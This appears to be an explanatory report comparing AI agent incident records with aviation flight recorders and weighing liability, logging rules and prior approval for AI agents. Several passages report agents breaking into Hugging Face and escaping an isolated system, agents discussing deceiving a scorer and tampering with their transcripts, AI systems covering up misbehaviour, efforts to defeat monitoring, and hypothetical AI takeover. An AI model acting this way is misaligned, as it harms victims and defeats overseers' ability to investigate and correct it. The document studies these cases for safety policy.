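Nakayashiki's own experiment is closer to what companies do after an incident. It used 256 invented tasks, each with a choice between a reliable tool and a less reliable one. In the key runs, an agent sensibly chose the reliable tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh copy of the same model then read the lesson, along with the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run. The copy picked the less reliable tool 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. The effect varied widely across the 11 models and was much smaller in the five from Anthropic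 and OpenAI than in some of the others.

The full record was available in every case, but one unlucky failure still influenced the next decision. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the record did not show whether failures were independent, and 4 points when it showed that they were. Some of the larger effect may have been reasonable caution, since a tool that has just failed might be broken. Asking the model to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand reduced how often it chose the worse tool from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. Using the same neutral instructions after success and failure, and allowing the model to answer that nothing needed to change, reduced this to 3.1 per cent. People who write up incidents could also allow for the conclusion that nothing needs to change, because an inquiry that must end with a recommendation may replace a good rule with a worse one.

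Judges can also give too much weight to someone else's verdict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge with access to a database confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly, but still failed the run because it deferred to a false cue from a supposed expert. It scored the run 0.70, while a judge without the cue scored it 0.99. METR's AI reviewers were similarly credulous, but towards the agents they were reviewing. Warnings may not solve this. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence of earlier scores, although the researchers tested these remedies on only one model and task.

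It is easier to hide the outcome from an AI judge than from a person, because a company can start a fresh copy of the model and give it only the log entries from before the decision. The company can do this for the harmful case and hundreds of harmless ones, and compare how often the judge would have intervened. This may not hide the outcome of a famous incident such as the Hugging Face break-in, because a model trained on later news could match the log to reports of how it ended.

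## What have flight recorders taught, and does the lesson carry over to AI?

Air accident investigators also know how a flight ended before they play back its recorders. But their main aim is to prevent the next crash rather than to assign blame. Airliners have carried recorders for this purpose since the 1960s.

### From the wreck to the rest of the fleet

An airliner has two recorders, in housings that can survive a violent impact and a fire. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls, often several times a second. American rules require at least 88 of them. The cockpit voice recorder picks up the pilots' conversation, radio calls and background noise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flying in the United States, and the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026)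 explains that investigators can work out engine speed, or when a system failed, from the sounds alone. The data might show that the nose went up, and the voices what the pilots thought was happening. (An AI agent's tool calls and written reasoning complement each other in a similar way.)

After a crash, investigators recover the recorders, put both recordings on one timeline and compare them with the wreckage, radar and maintenance records. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes it as an independent agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. The NTSB can't require those changes. The FAA decides whether airlines must replace a part, change software or retrain crews, and the airlines then make any required changes across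 the fleet.

None of this helps the people on the flight that crashed. What the recording is worth depends on how many later flights would have met the same fault. Suppose the fault causes a crash with probability r on each flight, the fleet makes n flights a day, and a fix takes T days. The expected number of further crashes before the fix is

r × n × T.

If a fault causes a crash on 1 in 500,000 flights and the fleet makes 1,000 flights a day, 0.2 crashes are expected during the 100 days it takes to fix the fault with the recorder's help, or about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. Without the recorder, investigators might need 1,000 days, and the expected number would be 2. Grounding the fleet prevents these crashes however long the investigation takes.

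### Records that came late, went unheeded or disappeared

Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The beacons on its recorders could transmit for only about 30 days, and searchers did not recover the recorders until May 2011. Automatic messages that the aircraft had sent to the airline suggested that its speed sensors had iced over, and within about three months of the crash, European regulators ordered airlines to replace that type of sensor. But the messages couldn't show what the pilots had done. The recorders revealed that one pilot had pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and that the crew never recognised this as a stall. Airlines had to wait two years for the evidence that their training needed to change.

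The recorder data came much sooner when Lion Air 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Divers recovered the data recorder three days later. It showed that a sensor had given false readings and that the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its own nose down. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to handle this, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Soon after the crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet.

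The new software was still not ready on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, although investigators had found the important evidence within weeks. That day, Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after many other regulators had done so.

The Lion Air recorder also held data from the aircraft's previous flight, on which the same fault had appeared. That crew managed to land but left important symptoms out of their maintenance report. The aircraft took off again the next morning before anyone had read the recorder data.

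In January 2024 a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines 1282 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Everyone survived. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and continued running after the landing, so it recorded over the whole event. Investigators established from the panel that four bolts were missing. They had more trouble finding out how that had happened, because Boeing could produce no record of the factory work when someone removed them.

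Both recorders on Jeju Air 2216 stopped about four minutes before it crashed at Muan, South Korea, in December 2024, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. The missing minutes covered much of the crew's response to a bird strike. The FAA says the latest voice recorders have a battery so they can keep recording if the aircraft loses power. An AI agent's log needs similar protection if the agent can crash the server that stores the log.

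Overwriting was an old problem by the time of the Alaska flight. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where other aircraft were waiting, and its voice recorder overwrote the audio of the approach before the airline realised how serious the incident was. In October 2018, the NTSB recommended that voice recorders on new aircraft store 25 hours of audio. Its report listed 14 events from 2003 to 2018 in which recorders overwrote the audio, and by January 2024 the NTSB had investigated at least 14 more.

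Congress required the change in 2024, and the FAA issued its final rule on 2 February 2026. (In May the FAA corrected typographical errors in it.) The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August 2026, gives these dates:

| Aircraft | When it needs a 25-hour recorder |
|---|---|
| Airliners built since 16 May 2025 | Already |
| Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |
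| Other aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with under 30 seats | If built from 2 February 2027 |
| Lighter aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | If built from 2 February 2029 |

A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, and Europe has required 25-hour recorders on new large aircraft since 2021. Yet in the United States, more than seven years passed between the recommendation and the final rule. AI companies that delete transcripts after 30 days should be able to change faster, but they also have to weigh their customers' privacy.

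### Reading the data from ordinary flights

Airlines can learn from flight recorders without waiting for a crash. Many copy the data after ordinary flights and run software that flags anything outside set limits, such as an approach flown too fast. American airlines call this flight operational quality assurance, and European ones call it flight data monitoring. If someone had done this overnight for the Lion Air aircraft, they might have kept it on the ground.

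Most of the benefit comes from patterns across many flights. Suppose an airline's pilots approach too fast on 2 per cent of flights overall, but on 10 per cent of flights into one airport. Because the same pilots do better elsewhere, the most likely explanation is something about that airport, such as a procedure that brings aircraft in too high. The airline can ask for a different procedure before an aircraft overruns the runway.

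The data record what the aircraft did but often not why, so the airline needs the pilots to explain. Pilots will be less candid if they could lose their licences for an honest answer. In American programmes, a gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, controls the link between the data and the pilots' names. The FAA generally does not use the data to punish anyone unless the act was criminal or deliberate.

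Pilots can also report their own mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA collects confidential reports for the FAA, and cites limited immunity from enforcement as a way to encourage reporting. Because NASA runs the system, pilots don't have to report their mistakes directly to the FAA, which licenses them.

Under Becker's model, pilots might take less care if they expect less punishment. Aviation can accept that risk partly because pilots are on the aircraft, which gives them a much stronger reason than punishment to be careful. Staff at AI companies have no such personal stake in what an agent does to a stranger's server. Protecting individual employees who report mistakes would therefore make more sense than giving their companies immunity.

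The evidence that routine analysis saves lives is encouraging but indirect. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between American airlines, manufacturers and regulators, says its work helped reduce the risk of death in commercial flying by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Flight data was one of its main sources. But airlines also installed better warning systems during those years, and there was no randomised comparison between airlines that analysed their data and airlines that did not, so the effect of the analysis alone is unknown.

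Routinely collected data did not prevent the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. The NTSB later found that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in a little over three years. In 85 of those cases they came much closer. The FAA had this data before the collision but had not moved the helicopter route.

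The NTSB (2026) made 74 findings and 50 recommendations after the collision. According to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026), the NTSB has been recommending equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are since 2008. A Senate bill to require it failed in the House by one vote in February 2026. That August, the NTSB complained that Congress had gone into recess without acting on a final bill.

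### Is an AI model like a fleet of aircraft?

Crash investigation is worth its cost because many aircraft share a design. Copies of an AI model are even more alike because they have identical weights, so a fault in one copy is present in all of them. A company that runs the model on its own servers can replace every copy within hours. Investigators of AI incidents can also put the same model back in the same situation many times, as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos 5. Air investigators can only approximate this in a simulator.

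But a model can also repeat a mistake much faster than an airline can. If a fault causes serious harm once in a million runs and customers start ten million runs a day, r × n is ten harms a day, compared with one crash every 500 days in the aviation example. Even if the company finds and fixes the fault within a day, about ten more people suffer.

Each version of a model is also used for a much shorter time than an airliner, which may fly for decades. METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. An investigation that takes months may end after most customers have moved to another version. Its findings will still be useful if the new version has the same fault, which is likely if the company trained both in similar ways. Investigators therefore need to trace the fault back to training, because a rule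 that stops one model from repeating an act may not fix the next model.

A model's harmful act is harder to explain than a sensor's failure. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful act does not by itself show that a model has harmful aims. It says that researchers looking into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. A developer that assumes the worst could retrain a model to fix a motive it never had and leave in place the confusing instruction that caused the harm.

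Unlike faulty sensors, AI agents also sometimes try to deceive investigators. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as critical to security. Later that month, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

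The greatest difference may be the size of the possible loss. A plane crash rarely kills more than a few hundred people, and the investigators, the regulator and the rest of the industry are still there afterwards. Aviation became safe partly by learning from many crashes. Nobody could learn in this way from an AI that had seized control, and even a lesser disaster, such as a pandemic started with an AI's help, could do more harm than any lesson from it could make up for. Shortening T does not help if the first event is a disaster on this scale.

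People can learn some lessons from near misses. The San Francisco incident injured nobody but still changed the rules on recorders, and AI companies can likewise learn from a break-in that did limited damage. This works for faults that first appear in milder forms, but it would work badly for an AI that behaved well until it could misbehave successfully, because there would be few or no near misses to study.

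Aviation relies on advance approval as well as on learning from failure. A manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that a new type of aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, and pilots need licences to fly it. Recorders help investigators find problems that these checks miss. The 737 MAX passed the checks with a serious flaw, which is a good argument for having recorders in addition to the checks.

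Because an airliner needs the regulator's approval to fly, the regulator can ground it. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the type involved in the Alaska incident the day after the panel blew out, long before investigators established the cause. Transport Topics' *NTSB News Updates* lists a more recent case, the MD-11, which the FAA allowed to fly again after a review by Boeing. American AI companies don't need a comparable licence to run a model. They can withdraw their own models, as OpenAI did with the one mainly responsible for the July attack. But if a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies.

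### Who would investigate an AI incident?

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies track such incidents and examine the worst in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

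Investigators would first find out which models took part, what safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause, for example in training runs that had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned fix would remove that cause.

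METR says that to do this, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The full process could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing the basic facts earlier. The METR and Redwood investigators of the July attack had much less access, and could not run the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had locked it away.

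OpenAI could set such terms because the investigators were there by invitation. European law doesn't fully solve this problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, providers of AI systems must investigate their own serious incidents but have no specific duty to report the results. The Act's panel of independent scientists can raise concerns about general-purpose models but cannot itself compel access, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). The same paper describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place evaluators inside AI companies with employee-level access and a right to publish. But the arrangement would be voluntary and rest on a contract.

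*Beyond Training* (2026) adopts aviation's principle that the operator, the regulator and the investigator should be separate institutions. Otherwise, it argues, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators to politicise them. A regulator that investigates an accident may have to judge its own mistakes, as the FAA would have had to over the helicopter route near Washington.

Two commentators quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body for serious AI incidents modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony. They point out that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. (They seem to mean the agents and OpenAI's systems, since Hugging Face investigated its own side.)

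Senator Edward Markey has proposed something close to this. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes his plan for a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, which could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. The board would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, much like the one pilots use. DiMolfetta reported in November 2026 that lawmakers from both parties were backing a bill for such a board (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

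Subpoena power would give Markey's board an advantage over the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could not demand evidence when it investigated the Microsoft email intrusion. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed that board's members in January 2025, so a new board would also need protection from the administration in power. Markey's board would mainly investigate cybersecurity incidents, and might not cover an agent that gave dangerous medical advice or falsified research without breaking into any system. Like the NTSB, it would have no regulatory powers and would depend on others to carry out its recommendations, though the NTSB can at least address its recommendations to a regulator with the power to ground a fleet.

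## Should the law rely on records and liability or on approval before the act?

An investigation board like the one Senator Markey proposes would start work only after an incident. Under a liability system, companies use AI agents as they see fit and pay for the harm that results, with action logs as evidence. Lawmakers can intervene earlier through regulation, which requires a company to meet conditions before its agent acts, such as passing a safety test or having a person approve dangerous commands.

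In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that whether liability or regulation works better depends on four things: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

### A £40 error and a week without electricity

Suppose an energy company with £100 million in assets uses AI agents. One overcharges a customer by £40. Another, with access to the control systems, cuts off a region's electricity for a week and causes £10 billion of harm.

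| | Overcharging by £40 | A week without electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The company | The company knows its equipment, but a regulator may know more about the effects on the region |
| Could the company pay? | Easily | About 1% of the harm |
| Could it escape a lawsuit? | Probably, because £40 isn't worth suing over | Probably not, if people can trace the cause |
| What would checking first cost? | More than correcting the errors | Little compared with the harm |

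If the billing agent sends 10,000 bills a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it makes ten errors a day, worth £400 in total. Having staff check every bill for a minute, at £20 an hour, would cost over £3,300 a day, so it is cheaper to keep a log and refund people.

Lawsuits are a poor way to get those refunds. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims receive. If the agent overcharged 100,000 customers by £40 each, the company would gain £4 million and perhaps nobody would sue. A consumer regulator with access to the log could find all the overcharged customers and order refunds. Courts could also raise damages to make up for the victims who don't sue. If only one victim in ten brings a successful claim, damages of ten times the harm restore the company's incentive to be careful.

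Neither remedy would work for the power cut. Like the electric utility in Shavell's nuclear example, the company can lose only its £100 million, so it has too little reason to pay for safeguards. Even a log that proved its fault beyond doubt would not increase the amount it could lose.

*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* gives the expense of writing and enforcing regulations as a reason to prefer liability for very unlikely events, since most of the effort would be wasted on accidents that never happen. It also gives companies' inability to pay as a reason for regulation. Both reasons apply to a rare catastrophe, but in this example the inability to pay matters more because it would leave victims with £9.9 billion of uncompensated losses.

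### Using both at once

The choice is rarely all or nothing. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out when to combine the two. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × h.

If the company has assets y and victims sue with probability q, the company instead minimises

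x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the two. It spends too little on care if q is less than 1 or if it has too few assets to cover the harm. A regulator has a different problem. It doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average. Safe companies then spend too much and dangerous ones too little.

In Shavell's numerical example, companies could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and spending x dollars on care reduces the chance of an accident to e^(−0.1x). A regulator acting alone should require everyone to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows the results when the regulator can also rely on liability.

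| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if used alone | Best required spending when combined with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When liability works fairly well, the regulator can set a lower minimum, because the more dangerous companies will exceed it to avoid being sued. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any company exceed the minimum.

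An action log mainly raises q, the chance that victims can prove who harmed them. Under liability alone, a company in the last row that could do $100,000 of harm would spend about $80 on care, when it should spend $92. If perfect records made a lawsuit certain, it would spend $87. It would still spend too little because it can't pay for all the harm, and better records can't fix that.

Developers of advanced AI usually know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability, but they may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, which favours regulation. A regulator can learn more by requiring developers to share test results and report incidents. Records of past failures then help it decide which actions need approval in future.

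### What companies must log and report

The main logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Public authorities can ask providers for access.

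*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't say which details to record about an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory, or tasks it passes to other agents. It also warns that keeping logs for six months may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually. Six months would have been too short for Anthropic's January break-in, which staff found about seven months later.

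These logging duties don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

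Separate rules cover the reporting of incidents.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | Without undue delay |
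| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the current text, lets a provider send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which the law firm Latham & Watkins says may include a product recall. If a company takes 14 days to discover an incident and 15 to report it, and the authority takes seven to respond, 36 days will have passed since the act. The company must investigate and correct the problem in the meantime, but the authority can't be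 relied on to stop harm that occurs within a month.

Pustozerova and colleagues write that Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026. If so, a company may have to report an incident more than a year before the Act requires it to keep the logs that would explain what happened.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but it doesn't require action logs. Illinois has adopted an audit law. Audits may reveal incidents that reporting duties don't, because a company can overlook incidents or keep quiet about them.

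### Reporting the incidents of 2026

OpenAI may have had no duty under the AI Act to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that Article 55 applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible was internal. A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and if that model was on the EU market by then, the duty might have covered the model's part in the attack.

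Article 73 would probably not have applied either, because hacking tests are not among the high-risk uses. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a security breach must be reported under Article 73 only if it causes a listed type of harm, such as injury or serious damage to property.

SB 53 is a closer case, because it doesn't exempt models used only inside a company. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. But it also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. During a test of hacking rather than deception, the July agents discussed deceiving an automated scorer, and some tried to tamper with their transcripts. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

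The deadline would also have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. If that was 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack, its public disclosure the next day came within 15 days. If it was 27 June, the date of the alert, a report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't easily check whether a company has filed one.

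Companies may be liable even when they have no duty to report. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that laws against unauthorised computer access could apply to parts of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and that breach of contract may be the easiest claim when an agent violates a website's terms. But a victim has to know about the break-in before it can sue, and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed. Data-breach laws have a similar weakness. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of the personal data it controls, but only counts from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach.

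OpenAI published its own framework for reporting incidents in September 2026. Such a framework can cover internal models that the law leaves out, but the company can also change the rules or decide that an incident doesn't qualify. Voluntary disclosure also puts the most diligent companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic announced a fourth break-in after searching hundreds of millions of transcripts, while a competitor that never searched would have had nothing to announce. Requiring companies by law to search after certain warning signs would reduce that disadvantage.

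Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish agents' transcripts. American states have so far relied on their existing powers. According to The Next Web, 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. An order to preserve documents can't bring back anything the company had already deleted.

### Privacy and trade secrets

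The energy company's logs would contain customers' addresses and payment histories, and privacy law forbids the company to keep these longer than it needs them. The AI Act's six-month minimum also does not apply where other EU or national law requires something different, particularly to protect personal data. A company that uses a high-risk system and has arranged for the model's developer to retain nothing would therefore need to keep its own log and be able to justify what it contains.

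Publishing full transcripts, as Delangue proposes, would expose much of this information. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest releasing different amounts of detail to the public, to researchers and to courts. They also warn that someone could attack a company's agent to force the company to reveal secrets in its incident report. Companies that fear this may report less. Giving the detailed version only to an authority with a duty of confidentiality would help, but the public would then have to trust the authority's summary.

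Mondaq's analysis recommends that companies choose one important task and try to work out from the records alone what the agent was told, which credentials it used, whom it contacted and which actions needed approval. It also recommends checking which of those records would still exist after 90 days. A company that does this before deciding what to delete might find that it can answer most of the questions without keeping customers' personal details.

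### Approval before high-stakes acts

Approval before the act can prevent harm that the company couldn't pay for, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading a log in time. It can also take little time if it is limited to the few actions that need it. Suppose the energy company's agents issue five commands a day that could cut off more than 1,000 homes. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each would need 50 minutes a day, which is worthwhile if it prevents a regional power cut.

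The AI Act already requires approval of this kind in one area. When a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by their face, two people must generally verify the match before anyone acts on it. The log must identify the people who did so, which makes it harder for them to approve matches carelessly and deny it later. (This is one of the rules postponed to December 2027.)

The main practical objection to prior approval is delay. An operator may have to disconnect a damaged power line within seconds to protect the rest of the grid, and waiting for a signature could cause the power cut that the rule was meant to prevent. Approving whole products also causes delays. A regulator that takes six months to review each new model holds back the safe ones too, and the developer may have a newer version ready by the time the review ends.

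Approval can also become a formality. If the company asked one engineer to approve 1,000 commands a day, she would have about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. If one command in 10,000 was dangerous, she would see one every ten working days. After thousands of harmless requests, she might well approve it out of habit. The company would then have her signature to show investigators, and might blame her for a mistake that its procedure had made likely.

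Companies can test how carefully engineers review commands by adding fake dangerous ones to the approval queue. If engineers approve six out of 20, their review provides much less protection than it appears to. A regulator could require companies to run such tests and report the results. It could also limit how many requests each person reviews, which would give companies a reason to ask for approval only when it matters.

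Containment avoids both delay and inattention. The energy company could install equipment that prevents its agents from together disconnecting more than 1,000 homes an hour, however convincing their reasons. The limit would work however fast the agents acted and at any time of night. But the designers have to foresee how an agent might get around it, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a system that was supposed to be isolated.

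Because approval and containment can fail, a company that has complied with the rules should normally remain liable for the harm it causes. Shavell notes that this is already the general principle in law. If compliance removed liability, a company that discovered a way around its own safeguards would have little financial reason to close the gap before the regulator changed the rules.
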